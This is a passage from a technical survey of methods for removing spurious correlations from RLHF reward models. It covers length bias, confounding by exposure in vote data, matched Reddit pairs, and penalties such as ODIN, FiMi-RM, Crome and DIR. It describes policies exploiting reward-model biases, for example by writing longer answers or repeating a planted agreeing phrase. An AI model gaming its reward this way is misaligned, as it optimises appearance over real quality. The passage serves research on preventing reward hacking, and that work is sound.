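Even so, *ODIN* reports that GPT-4 judged policies trained on r_Q better than policies trained on an ordinary reward model at nearly every average length. Subtracting a fixed number of points per token also helped, but less. In a small human study, eight college students compared answers from policies with similar average answer lengths and preferred ODIN's at each of the three lengths tested. Without this matching, a preference for long or short answers could have decided the result.

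### Correcting a score after training

Developers can also remove an attribute from the score of a finished reward model. ArmoRM, an open reward model from 2024, rates each response on multiple qualities, including verbosity. Its developers subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the other ratings. They choose the multiple so that the adjusted rating is uncorrelated with verbosity over a reference set of responses. The correction takes little compute, but a multiple chosen on the reference set may not remove the correlation for a policy that writes differently.

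*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the correction locally. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as a linear regression on neighbouring points, carried out when the reward model is in use. Suppose that responses of about 600 words average 4.0 and those of about 200 words average 3.0. A 600-word response that scores 4.5 is then 0.5 above the average for its length, while a 200-word response that scores 3.8 is 0.8 above, so the shorter one ranks higher after the correction. The correction is fair only if responses of the two lengths are equally good on average.

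Neither correction would work for exposure. In the original table, a model whose only input is the text learns to give 2.5 points per example, when the correct value is 1. All new outputs get the same assumed exposure, so either correction would subtract the same amount from every score, and the model would still give 2.5 points per example. Exposure has to be in the model during training, while q is learning how much the text contributes to the score.

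### Fitting a curved length effect

ODIN and a fixed penalty per token both treat the effect of length as linear, but a score can depend on length without being linearly correlated with it. If responses of 50, 100 and 150 tokens score 0, 1 and 0, the correlation is zero, but a policy can still gain a point by writing 100 tokens.

Zhao and colleagues deal with this in FiMi-RM, which trains in three stages. They first train an ordinary reward model and let it acquire a length bias. They then train a small network, which can learn a curve, to turn a response's length alone into a number that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward. In the last stage, they train the reward model to predict people's choices while keeping its score uncorrelated with the small network's output. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps, so that the curve stays up to date as the bias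 changes.

The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A straight line would have overcorrected long responses or undercorrected short ones.

Zhao and colleagues compared four reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B as the starting models. The first column of results below is derived from their reported accuracies, and the corresponding figure for people is 58%. The other columns describe the responses each reward model selected in best-of-8. The win rate compares these responses with the starting model's own answers, using GPT-4 as judge and AlpacaEval's length control.

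| Reward model | Picked the longer response (Qwen / Gemma) | Length-controlled win rate (Qwen / Gemma) | Average tokens (Qwen / Gemma) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 65% / 69% | 68.3% / 62.9% | 148 / 179 |
| Fixed length penalty | 63% / 66% | 69.2% / 62.7% | 144 / 158 |
| ODIN | 63% / 63% | 71.4% / 63.5% | 115 / 168 |
| FiMi-RM | 57% / 54% | 72.6% / 66.7% | 125 / 123 |

ODIN still improved on the ordinary reward model here, but by less than one point on Gemma. FiMi-RM did better on both models. Each reward model also relabeled 8,000 preference pairs, and policies were then trained on those labels with direct preference optimization, which adjusts the policy from pairs without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. For Qwen, FiMi-RM's labels gave a length-controlled win rate of 62.2% and responses averaging 174 tokens, while ODIN's gave 58.9% and 244 tokens.

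ODIN has therefore had mixed results in later comparisons. In second-hand figures, it also falls well behind Cai and colleagues' method, which trains on the same text under two prompts. But the two newer methods come from overlapping teams that each tested their own work, and Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error for their win rates. An independent comparison would be more convincing.

Zhao and colleagues also question whether a reward should be entirely unrelated to length, since people often want the detail that a longer answer provides. Their Gemma model may already overcorrect for length, because it picked the longer response less often than people did.

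None of these reward models had data on exposure. A developer who has such data could use FiMi-RM's curve without the decorrelation. They would train q(x, y) + g(z), where g is a small network that receives only the number of viewers, and delete g after training. Text only partly reveals exposure, so q can't fully reproduce g, and the votes help determine the split between the two. Forcing q to be uncorrelated with exposure would do harm if better writers attract larger audiences, because q would have to score their work no higher, on average, than anyone else's.

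## Why correlated attributes are hard to separate

Giving exposure its own input or term works well if the training data contain many exceptions to the correlation, such as cheerful answers that few people saw, and if the site recorded exposure accurately. Vote data often have too few exceptions and inaccurate exposure records, and some of the resulting errors don't shrink as the developer collects more data.

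### Too few exceptions

In the running example, tone and exposure have a correlation of 0.5. A regression that includes both can learn about tone only from the part of its variation that exposure doesn't predict. If their correlation is ρ, that part is 1 − ρ² of the total, so the variance of the estimated effect is

1/(1 − ρ²)

times what it would be without the correlation. The table shows the consequences for a developer with 1,000 pairs, if the vote gap also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

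| Correlation between tone and exposure | Variance multiplied by | 95% margin of error on tone's effect |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | ±0.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | ±0.07 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | ±0.14 |
| 0.99 | 50 | ±0.44 |

At a correlation of 0.99, the developer can't tell whether readers ignore tone or each unit of it adds 0.4 votes. Matching the precision in the first row would take 50 times as many pairs.

Counting pairs gives a similar result. Suppose half the answers are cheerful and half plain, half have wide exposure and half narrow, and the two answers in each pair are drawn independently. A pair helps to separate the effects of tone and exposure unless the answers match on both or the more cheerful one was also the more widely seen. For example, a pair helps if its answers differ in tone but had the same exposure. About 62% of pairs help when the correlation between tone and exposure is 0, 10%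 when it is 0.9 and 1% when it is 0.99.

When the correlation is 1, there is no overlap. As with the length tags, every way of splitting the 0.8 votes per unit between exposure and tone predicts the votes equally well, so the training method determines the split. A common penalty on the squared weights would assign 0.4 to each, and tone would still add 0.4 votes per unit when the developer held exposure fixed.

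Kobalczyk and van der Schaar discuss the same condition for features of the text. No dataset contains every possible answer, so a reward model has to generalize from features it has seen in other answers. They show that this is sound if every combination of the relevant features can occur and nothing unmeasured confounds the labels. In real answers, some combinations are missing or rare. Questions about work mostly get formal replies, so there is little data on informal ones. Complete answers are seldom short, which makes it hard to learn how much people value completeness and brevity separately.

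Weak correlations may not need much correction. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) offers some evidence from images. It compares methods for stopping a classifier from relying on a spurious attribute, testing them on data where the attribute's association with the label is reversed. On altered handwritten digits, the methods did not substantially outperform ordinary training when up to 85% of the training images with a given label also had the associated attribute. At 95%, most of them raised the AUC by roughly 5 to 10 points. The gains on chest X-rays were more variable.

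The correlations most worth correcting may also be the hardest to correct. But digits are easy to recognize, so a digit classifier gains little from using a weak clue. The quality of an answer is much harder to judge, so a reward model may rely on tone even when the correlation is too weak to harm a digit classifier.

### Attributes that the text determines

Overlap seems impossible when the attribute is part of a text's content. In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch (2022) ask how much a polite tone changes an email's reply time. Topic and writing level might affect both tone and reply time, so an analyst would like to compare polite and rude emails that are otherwise the same. But an analyst who adjusts for the entire text has no emails to compare, because the same words can't be polite in one email and rude in another.

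Gui and Veitch adjust for only part of the information in the email. They train a language model with two output layers, one predicting the reply time if the email is polite and the other if it is rude. With a single output layer, the model could ignore the politeness label and infer the tone from the text, much as a reward model could ignore a length tag. The two predictions together summarize whatever else in the email affects the reply time, and leave out words that only signal politeness. The analyst then estimates the probability that an email with a given summary is polite, and uses it to compare polite and rude emails with similar summaries. If the probability is close to 0 or 1, the polite and rude emails still lack overlap.

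A simpler method is to average the difference between the model's two predictions. In Gui and Veitch's tests, that estimate was badly biased, and its confidence intervals almost never contained the true effect.

Their method rests on three conditions:

- The text must reveal every common cause of the attribute and the outcome.
- Readers must always perceive the tone that the writer intended.
- Emails with the same remaining content must come in both polite and rude versions.

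Votes fail the first condition if authors with large followings write more cheerfully, because the text doesn't show the size of a following. A developer would have to add exposure to the summary. The second condition may not hold for sarcastic text, and a sentiment classifier adds its own errors. Even when all three conditions hold, the result is a single average effect. A developer could use it to decide how many points to allow for tone, but not to score a new answer.

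### Noisy records of exposure

A view counter may count bots and repeat visits, and a follower count only roughly indicates how many people saw a particular answer. In the running example, true exposure has a variance of 1. Suppose the recorded value is true exposure plus random noise, also with a variance of 1, so that half the variance of the recorded value is noise.

The developer fits a weight b_e on recorded exposure and a weight b_t on tone. Least squares chooses the weights that leave the error uncorrelated with both inputs, which gives two equations:

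2b_e + 0.5b_t = 0.8

0.5b_e + b_t = 0.4

The 2 is the variance of the record, the 0.5 is its covariance with tone, and the right-hand sides are the covariances of the vote gap with the record and with tone. The second equation gives b_t = 0.4 − 0.5b_e. Putting this into the first gives 1.75b_e = 0.6, so

b_e = 0.34 and b_t = 0.23.

Tone should have a weight of 0, and without any control it had 0.40. The noisy control therefore removed only 43% of the error. As before, collecting more votes won't remove the rest.

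In general, if λ is the share of the record's variance that reflects true exposure, the share of the error that remains is

(1 − λ)/(1 − λρ²).

A record with 10% noise leaves 13% of the error when tone and exposure correlate at 0.5, but 37% when they correlate at 0.9. A record that is half noise leaves 84% when the correlation is 0.9, because recorded exposure is then a poor measure of true exposure, while tone is nearly as good a measure as true exposure itself.

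If the developer has two records with independent errors of the same size, the correlation between them estimates λ. In a linear model, the developer can then subtract the noise variance, which changes the 2 in the first equation to 1 and gives the correct weights, 0.8 and 0. A neural reward model has no single number to correct this way. The correction also fails if the errors are related to tone, for instance if the site doesn't count views from an app whose users write more cheerfully.

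### Attributes that people partly value

Suppose readers value warmth at 0.3 votes per unit, and confounding by exposure adds another 0.4. The table compares different corrections. The last column uses the KL-penalized objective with β = 0.25, for which the best policy raises average warmth by the weight divided by β.

| Correction | Weight on warmth | Rise in average warmth, in standard deviations |
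|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.70 | 2.8 |
| Control for the half-noise record | 0.53 | 2.1 |
| Control for true exposure | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| Remove all dependence on warmth | 0 | 0 |

One position is that the score shouldn't depend on warmth at all. One advantage is that the developer only has to measure warmth and know roughly how it came to be associated with votes, and doesn't need any record of exposure. The resulting error is also fairly mild under optimization. With no reward for warmth, optimization doesn't directly push the policy away from its initial warmth, whereas a weight of 0.53 makes it overshoot.

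The other position is that a reward model should keep the 0.3, because a developer who deletes it overrules readers. The starting policy may write cold condolence letters, and a score that ignores warmth won't improve them. LMSYS's successors at Chatbot Arena had a similar worry about controlling for tone, since positive answers may really be better. But to keep the right amount, the developer needs either an accurate record of exposure with good overlap or an experiment in which people compare warm and plain versions under the same conditions, and a separate figure for each kind of request.

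The choice depends mainly on how well the developer can estimate the 0.3 points per unit of warmth. If the only evidence is a regression on a record that is half noise, removing warmth entirely will probably do less damage under strong optimization. If the developer has measured the effect in an experiment, they can train a score that ignores warmth and then add the 0.3 points per unit as an explicit term. That term would still reward very effusive text, so it would need an upper limit.

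### Unmeasured causes and credit that moves

Controlling for one attribute can increase the reward for another. Suppose tone, emojis and exposure all have correlations of 0.5 with one another, and exposure affects votes but tone and emojis do not. A linear reward model trained without a record of exposure gives tone and emojis a weight of 0.27 each. If the developer retrains the model and prevents it from using tone, the weight on emojis rises to 0.40. A policy trained on the new score would write plainer sentences with more emojis.

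Fitting both weights together and then deleting the tone term improves the emoji weight to 0.27. Supplying accurate exposure brings both weights to 0. Similarly, in Stoddard's model, the term for a post's current score absorbed part of the effect of the post's position.

*Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) studies penalties meant to stop neural networks from using a known shortcut. When the penalties fail, the networks' predictions correlate almost perfectly with the shortcut, and their performance on test data drops. The predictions also correlate more with other variables as those variables become more correlated with the shortcut. The networks may be shifting their reliance to those variables, but the same pattern would appear even if they used only the shortcut.

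Correcting for only some confounders can make a weight less accurate. On a forum where experts write dryly, their answers may win votes for being correct in ways that the reward model can't detect. If the true weight of cheerfulness is 0, and this effect lowers the estimate by 0.3 while exposure raises it by 0.4, the errors nearly cancel and the estimate is 0.1. Controlling for exposure alone changes the estimate to −0.3.

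The rater's identity can also be an unmeasured cause. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's work, medical experts liked jargon and also asked the questions that led to answers containing it. Recording each user's expertise lets a reward model learn separate preferences for experts and lay users, but only if both groups have rated answers with and without jargon. If lay users have never seen jargon, identifying them as lay users doesn't show how they would react to it.

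Assigning prompts to raters at random would break the link between what raters like and what they see. Their tastes would still differ, so a reward model that averages over everyone could still suit one group badly. Votes are also affected by this link, because readers choose which threads to open. The effect is harder to correct in votes because a public total usually doesn't show who voted.

Random variation in exposure can help when some causes are unrecorded. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* cites a framework that uses an instrumental variable to remove confounding during alignment. An instrumental variable changes the suspected cause and has no other connection with the outcome. To measure how exposure affects votes, a site could move randomly chosen answers up the page. If the move raises recorded exposure by 1 unit on average and votes by 0.8, each unit of exposure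 adds 0.8 votes on average.

Random noise in the record doesn't change that ratio. In the running example, the developer could subtract 0.8 times recorded exposure from each answer's votes and train on the result, which would give tone a weight of 0. The earlier warning about correcting votes in advance doesn't apply here, because random placement keeps an answer's quality from influencing the estimate. The method assumes that exposure has the same effect on votes for every answer and that position affects votes only through exposure. The second assumption fails if readers take a high position as a sign of quality.

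### Independence overall or within each label

A developer who wants a score to ignore an attribute such as tone needs a way to measure whether it does. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) define the aim as giving a text the same score it would have had if only the attribute had been different. Nobody observes that other version of the text, so they work out how the scores should be distributed in ordinary data if the aim has been met.

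In their running example, a model predicts how many people will mark a product review as helpful, and its prediction changes when someone replaces "Great shoes!" with "Bad shoes!". They consider two ways sentiment could be correlated with helpful votes without causing them.

One reason sentiment and helpful votes can be correlated is confounding. Perhaps books get more positive reviews than clothes, and people who buy books are also more generous with helpful votes. In this case, a score that ignores sentiment should have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews overall.

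The second is selection, where the label and the attribute both influence which texts enter the dataset. Here the score should have the same distribution whatever the attribute's value, but only among texts with the same label. This result also requires no confounding and that, once the attribute is known, the parts of the text it doesn't affect contain everything useful for predicting the label. The same test applies when the label comes first and shapes the text, as when someone decides on a star rating and then writes a review to explain it.

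The two tests can conflict. In a hypothetical set of 400 forum posts, half are good and half are poor, and half of each group is cheerful. Cheerful posts get more exposure, and 90% of the good ones and 50% of the poor ones succeed, compared with 50% and 10% of plain posts. A perfect measure of quality has the same distribution for cheerful and plain posts overall. Among successful posts, however, 64% of the cheerful ones are good, compared with 83% of the plain ones, so the same measure gives plain posts higher scores on average. Forcing the scores of successful cheerful and plain posts to have the same distribution would give cheerful posts credit for their exposure.

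The front-page posts described earlier give the opposite result, since 57% of the cheerful ones were good, compared with 80% of the plain ones. A perfect measure of quality would therefore give the plain posts a higher average score, while still giving equally good posts the same score whatever their tone. Forcing the two averages to be equal would reward cheerfulness.

Veitch and colleagues enforce either condition by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty grows with the difference between the score distributions, which they measure with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. To test the method on helpful votes, they trained models on 58,393 Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewelry, with star ratings as a proxy for sentiment. They set different thresholds for positive and negative reviews, so that 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative reviews counted as helpful.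 Then they tested the models on data with other proportions.

The ordinary model did worse than chance when 80% of the positive reviews and 20% of the negative ones counted as helpful. Models with the overall penalty, which suits confounding, did better in this case, though they were somewhat less accurate on data like their training data. Their predictions also changed less when the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives.

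In a second task, the model had to predict whether a product carried the tag "Clothing". The product shapes the text of its review, so the penalty within labels is the right one. Using the overall penalty instead made the model *more* sensitive to swapped adjectives.

These experiments support the theory, but the researchers created the confounding themselves by moving the thresholds. Real vote data may have both confounding and selection, because exposure affects votes and popular posts are more likely to be included in a dataset. Neither result for votes covers that case. A developer could avoid the selection by sampling from all posts, and then use the overall penalty.

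Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a score to ignore the attribute. The overall test also assumes that the parts of a text unaffected by tone are statistically independent of tone. If better writers are also more cheerful, the penalty will remove some of the reward for good writing, as Veitch and colleagues acknowledge.

Even a score that perfectly removed the effects of a reviewer's enthusiasm would discard some useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, and the added detail would help readers on any site. The score couldn't reward that detail because enthusiasm contributed to it.

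In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang and colleagues adapt the penalty to reward models. They sort responses into bins by length or another attribute, and penalize differences in score distributions between the bins. One version compares all responses together, and the other compares preferred and rejected responses separately. The first version is better for vote pairs affected by exposure, according to the theory, if the pairs come from an unselected sample.

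### Recovering the factors that matter

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, try to remove the attribute before training the reward model. They suppose that a small set of hidden factors generates each text. Some of the factors depend on a surrogate, a recorded variable that represents the spurious attribute, and the others don't. They prove that an analyst can recover the second group as a whole, though not necessarily each factor in it, if the following assumptions hold:

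- Each text corresponds to exactly one set of hidden factors, so that nothing relevant is missing from the text.
- The factors worth keeping are statistically independent of the surrogate.
- The surrogate has a wide enough influence. Any event that involves the spurious factors must be more likely at one value of the surrogate than at another.

With vote data, the first assumption is doubtful because an answer may report an experiment without revealing whether the author did it. The second is the most doubtful because if people with large followings write better answers, skill depends on the surrogate, and the method will discard skill along with the cheerful tone. The data could meet the third assumption for cheerful tone if exposure varies a lot and tone varies with it.

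Ng and colleagues train a network to compress each text into a short list of numbers and rebuild the text from them. They require one part of the list to be independent of the surrogate, and give only that part to the reward model. On artificial data, where they knew the true factors, the recovered and true factors predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

They also ran two tests on text. In the first, the words "Yes, you are right." appeared mostly with the preferred answers in training. In the second, the reward model judged whether shoe reviews were positive or negative, after training on positive reviews that mentioned color and negative reviews that mentioned size. The researchers then varied these associations and recorded each model's lowest accuracy.

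| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Color and size |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ng and colleagues' method | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Wang and colleagues' penalty | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The new method did best even though Ng and colleagues chose the competing penalty's strength to favor that penalty. In the shoe test, a reward model trained on all the recovered numbers scored only 0.55, which suggests that the gain depends on discarding the spurious part and not just on compression.

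An accuracy of 0.63 is still low for a choice between two answers. In the first test, the method stayed within 0.05 of a reward model trained without the planted phrase, so the small size of the language models, BERT and GPT-2, probably explains much of the low accuracy. A fixed phrase is also far easier to isolate than a cheerful tone spread through a whole answer.

Ng and colleagues prove a second theorem for developers who have no surrogate. The method uses several labellers whose preferences depend on different factors, and keeps the factors they all share. Each labeller's reward must be a weighted sum of the factors, and both the texts and the weights must vary enough. Every labeller must care about every factor worth keeping, and no spurious factor may influence all of them. The proof also requires that the solution have no more factors than the true number, which a developer wouldn't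 know. The researchers did not test this version.

Ordinary vote totals don't meet these conditions because they combine the votes of many people. A developer could treat each community as one labeller, which might remove a fondness for slang or emojis that only some communities have. But if every community shows popular authors' posts to more people, a style those authors share will look like something everyone values, and the method will keep it.

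## Matched pairs, edited examples and changes inside the model

Many vote datasets include posting times but no view counts, so a developer can't give the reward model each text's exposure. But the developer can train an ordinary reward model on pairs of posts that went up in the same community within seconds of each other. The effect of posting time on exposure then cancels, as the effect of a question's audience does when both texts answer the same question.

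### Posts made at nearly the same time

*Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock* (Hessel, Lee and Mimno, 2017) built pairs of this kind from six Reddit communities where people post captioned pictures. On r/aww, which is mostly for cute animal pictures, posts submitted at 6 a.m. had a mean score of about 64, and those submitted at 7 a.m. had a mean score of about 93.

Hessel and colleagues rejected dividing each score by the average for its hour because a single hit raises the average and makes everything posted near it look poor. That method might seem simpler and would keep more of the data, but small communities also have too few posts to average. On r/FoodPorn, only 44% of posts had at least five others to compare with in their time window.

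On r/aww and r/pics, the two posts in a pair were 15 seconds apart on average and never more than 30. Smaller communities needed wider windows, and the r/FoodPorn pairs were 53 minutes apart on average. The researchers kept a pair only if the higher score was at least twice the lower and at least 20 points above it. They also dropped posts that scored below 2.

Matching doesn't require estimating how posting time affects popularity, or choosing a reference value when the reward model scores new text. But it discards a lot of data. The r/pics pairs contain at most 88,000 of the roughly 2.5 million posts that linked to the image host Imgur, though some of that loss comes from removing duplicates, albums and animations.

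Matching on time also doesn't control for the author's following. Suppose that half the variance in exposure in the running example comes from the hour of posting and half from the author's following. Matching reduces the weight on tone from 0.4 to 0 if cheerful posts get more exposure only because they are posted at better hours, but the weight stays at 0.4, however close together the posts are, if they get it only because their authors have larger followings. To match on the author as well, Hessel and colleagues would have had to drop at least 75% of the r/pics posts, because those users had deleted their accounts or posted only once.

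A large score gap is less likely to be random noise, but it can also come from early luck that snowballed, so the rule about score gaps may favor pairs in which herding was strong. People shown 20 pairs from each community picked the winner 60% to 73% of the time, so the content clearly mattered but left much of the outcome unexplained.

### Pairs that the later comment won

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 communities, such as r/askculinary and r/legaladvice. To correct for how long each comment was visible, it includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. (One list in Stanford's description of the data states the rule the wrong way round, but the explanation there and the data fields agree on this version.)

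A small calculation shows the rule's benefits and drawbacks. Suppose the difference in quality between the later and the earlier comment is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the earlier comment's head start is worth 1 point.

| Which comment is better | Which has more votes | Share of pairs | Kept? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 50% | No |
| Later, by less than 1 point | Earlier | 34% | No |
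| Later, by more than 1 point | Later | 16% | Yes |

Raw votes would give the wrong winner in 34% of pairs. If the head start is the only unfair advantage, the rule gives the right winner in every pair it keeps, but it keeps only 16% of all pairs. According to Spangher and colleagues' figures, the rule would discard about two thirds of the pairs from StackExchange's mathematics site.

Because the later comment always wins in the pairs that remain, a reward model can also learn to favor any wording that is typical of late comments. Suppose 20% of later comments and 2% of earlier ones mention someone else's answer, and that this is unrelated to quality. Among the kept pairs in which only one comment does so, that comment wins 92% of the time. In the unfiltered data, mentioning another answer would have been associated with losing, because later comments usually lost.

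A developer can't fix this by also giving the model the posting times. Posting order predicts every label perfectly, so the model could learn to predict the labels without using the text, as in the earlier example where the developer supplied the final score. The developer therefore has to choose between the filter and conditioning on time. With the filter, the developer could keep only pairs posted close together, since the dataset records the gap in seconds and two comments written in the same few minutes are less likely to differ in this way.

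Votes on Reddit also affect a comment's position, and voters can see the score. In *Is sorting method considered during data collection?*, a discussion on the dataset's page, a user asks whether this matters. The dataset's creators reply that the winning comment must have overcome these advantages at some point, even if it later benefited from them. They accept that early voters have more influence than late ones, but don't consider this much of a problem in practice, partly because models trained on these votes predict held-out votes about as accurately as models trained on Anthropic's paid comparisons predict held-out comparisons. But accuracy on votes can't show whether the problem matters, as the example of exposure and tone showed.

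Stanford also started from each community's 1,000 highest-scoring posts, searched for similar ones, and kept only posts scoring at least 10 and comments scoring at least 2. This selection resembles the front-page example, in which selecting successful posts made cheerfulness look like a fault.

### Picsart's shared profile and view threshold

Picsart, which runs an image-editing platform, used view counts to choose training examples. In *Social Reward*, Isajanyan, Shatveryan and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model for generated images on the behaviour of about 1.5 million users. They measured an image's popularity by how often other users had reused it in their own edits, which the platform calls remixing.

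The platform posted all the images under one public profile, so no image gained from its creator's following. This is better than any statistical correction because it removes the cause. A forum could do something similar by hiding authors' names until voting closes.

For each prompt, the researchers paired a popular image with an unpopular one. Popular images were in the top 1% by number of remixes over ten months, or had been remixed by an influential user. Unpopular images had no remixes but enough views to show that people had seen them and passed them over. The researchers set this threshold at the 99th percentile of the number of views remixed images had received before their first remix. For example, if 99% of remixed images had been first remixed within 500 views, an image with 600 views and no remixes would count as unpopular, while one with 40 views would be left out.

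Unlike raw counts, this separates unwanted images from unseen ones, but it doesn't equalize exposure. The article says that the unpopular images had "relatively close exposure time" to the popular ones, but its detailed procedure sets only a minimum number of views for the unpopular images, so a popular image could have had many times more. The data also exclude everything between the two extremes, and the rule about influential users brings back some of the social influence that the shared profile removed.

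The resulting model picked the popular image in 69.7% of test pairs, compared with 62.6% for the best existing model. The same procedure produced the training and test pairs, so both would share any bias it introduced.

### Answers borrowed from other prompts

A developer can make new pairs instead of choosing among existing ones. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this in *RRM*, an early example, to stop reward models from relying on features unrelated to the prompt, such as bold text or a stock opening phrase.

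They start with a prompt and its two answers, then borrow four answers from two other prompts chosen at random. These six answers form 15 pairs. One is the original pair, which keeps its label. Eight pairs combine one of the prompt's own answers with a borrowed one, and the prompt's own answer is labelled as preferred. The last six pairs contain only borrowed answers, neither of which is relevant to the prompt, so they count as ties and training pushes their two scores towards each other.

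Suppose that 60% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones use bold text. Borrowed answers come from both groups, so 40% of them use it. Across the nine pairs with a winner, 42% of winners and 38% of losers have bold text, so the gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to about 4. The developer doesn't need to know that bold text is a problem, and the method's only drawback is longer training.

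Liu and colleagues offer a proof that the new pairs entirely remove the influence of such features, but this conclusion seems too strong. A reward model could give a bonus for bold text only when the answer is relevant to the prompt. It would still rank every relevant answer above every borrowed one and score all irrelevant answers equally, so the new pairs would not remove the bonus.

In their experiments, a reward model based on Gemma-2-9b-it improved from 80.61% to 84.15% on RewardBench. A policy trained using it won 52.49% of comparisons on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 33.46% for one trained using the ordinary reward model. Both benchmarks are general tests that don't show which features lost their influence.

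The method treats anything that would be attractive under every prompt as an artefact, including clear sentences and correct spelling. It also assumes that the rejected answer is at least acceptable, since it has to beat the borrowed answers. This is reasonable when a language model wrote the rejected answer for the prompt, but a heavily downvoted forum reply may be spam.

### Answers edited to be better or worse

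*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) edits answers to change their quality, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues edited them to add a known bias. Its method, Crome, first prompts a language model to list the attributes that make an answer to the question good, such as accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites an answer to make one of these attributes better or worse while changing as little else as possible. Crome treats the better version as the preferred one.

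Rewriting an answer to change one attribute nearly always changes others. Removing facts from an answer, for example, will probably shorten it, and a reward model could learn from the pair that short answers are bad. To counter this, Srivastava and colleagues attach the same two answers to an unrelated question and label them a tie. They do the same with pairs from the original data, then keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model classifies incorrectly or with low confidence.

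Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. One line of the article gives the average gain as 4.5%. Its advantage in best-of-n selection also held as n increased. This is encouraging because rare flaws in a reward model are more likely to affect which response is selected when n is larger.

Crome requires the developer to know less about the spurious attributes than conditioning does, but more about quality. It also needs many calls to a language model, and the reward model learns the language model's criteria for a good answer. Those criteria may be better than votes for judging facts and reasoning, but for a joke or a condolence letter they may replace readers' taste with something blander.

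In both methods, the weight on a feature like tone falls mainly because of the ties. In the simplest linear case, one tie for every pair of votes would halve the weight on a cheerful tone from 0.4 to 0.2. If part of that weight reflected how much readers really valued cheerfulness, the ties would halve that part too. Conditioning on an accurate record of exposure would remove only the part due to exposure.

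### Penalizing differences between groups

Other methods leave the data alone and change what the reward model learns from it. One is the penalty that Wang and colleagues adapted from Veitch's work, which has an unconditional version (all responses together) and a conditional one (preferred and rejected responses separately). (They describe the penalty as acting on the model's internal representation, but the loss they print applies it to the score.)

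In one experiment, they added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response 80% of the time and to the rejected response otherwise. They trained policies with each reward model and drew 50 responses to each test prompt. The table shows how often all 50 responses to a prompt contained the phrase.

| Reward model | Prompts where all 50 responses had the phrase |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.64% |
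| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

The conditional version may have done better because the label determined where the phrase appeared, and Veitch's theory favors the conditional version in that case. For votes affected by exposure, the theory favors the unconditional version, which did much worse here. The test is also less about sycophancy than it sounds. The user suggested the *correct* answer in every prompt, so the phrase was true, and the experiment measured whether a policy repeats a stock phrase.

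In a second experiment, the task was to classify reviews as positive or negative. The correct classification was the preferred response, so the experiment did not test whether the reward model scored positive text higher. Wang and colleagues arranged the training data so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food in restaurant reviews. The table averages their results over three concepts for each source of reviews. Bias is the average size of the concept's effect on predictions, in either direction.

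| Reviews | Measure | Ordinary | Conditional | Unconditional |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yelp | Accuracy when the concept is present | 70.1% | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| Yelp | Bias | 13.9 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| IMDB | Accuracy when the concept is present | 73.9% | 57.6% | 88.0% |
| IMDB | Bias | 18.2 | 6.2 | 11.7 |
| Amazon shoes | Accuracy when the concept is present | 67.0% | 82.4% | 65.3% |
| Amazon shoes | Bias | 9.9 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

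The conditional penalty always gave the smallest bias, but on IMDB its accuracy was not far above guessing. A classifier that guesses at random has no bias, so low bias means little on its own. The more accurate version varied by dataset, so a developer would need a trustworthy test set to choose between them.

### Removing information about the attribute

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, argue that such penalties can distort the scores. Their method, DIR, works on pairs. A small classifier looks at the difference between the model's internal states for the two responses and tries to tell which response is longer, or which has the suspected attribute. The reward model learns to predict people's choices while making the classifier's job harder. (The printed formula has the sign of this term reversed, so a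 developer who copied it would be training the model to keep the information.)

DIR needs attribute labels only during training, and it can handle curved relationships. To test DIR on formatting, Li and colleagues added training pairs in which the two responses were identical except that the preferred one was in bold, and similar pairs for lists. The bold pairs made up only 0.7% of the training data, yet the ordinary reward model then favored bold text in 89.0% of test pairs. Such pairs have a large influence because only the formatting can explain the label. DIR reduced the preference for bold text to 51.2% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 52.0%.

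Deleting the planted pairs worked as well, with 49.0% for bold text and 52.5% for lists. Li and colleagues prefer DIR because deletion lowered accuracy on RewardBench by 4 to 8 percentage points. It is odd that accuracy fell so much after removing about 2% of the data, all of it falsely labelled, and the article gives no margins of error.

The correlation between score and length fell only modestly, from 0.533 to 0.468. In the training data, the rejected responses were longer on average than the preferred ones, so the ordinary model's tendency to score longer responses higher did not simply reproduce a preference in the labels.

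Like *ODIN*'s length loss, DIR can go too far when good answers tend to have more of the attribute. With exposure, it can also distort the weight on tone. Suppose that exposure has a correlation of 0.3 with quality and 0.5 with tone, and that quality and tone are unrelated. A linear score built from the two will be unrelated to exposure only if it is proportional to

quality − 0.6 × tone.

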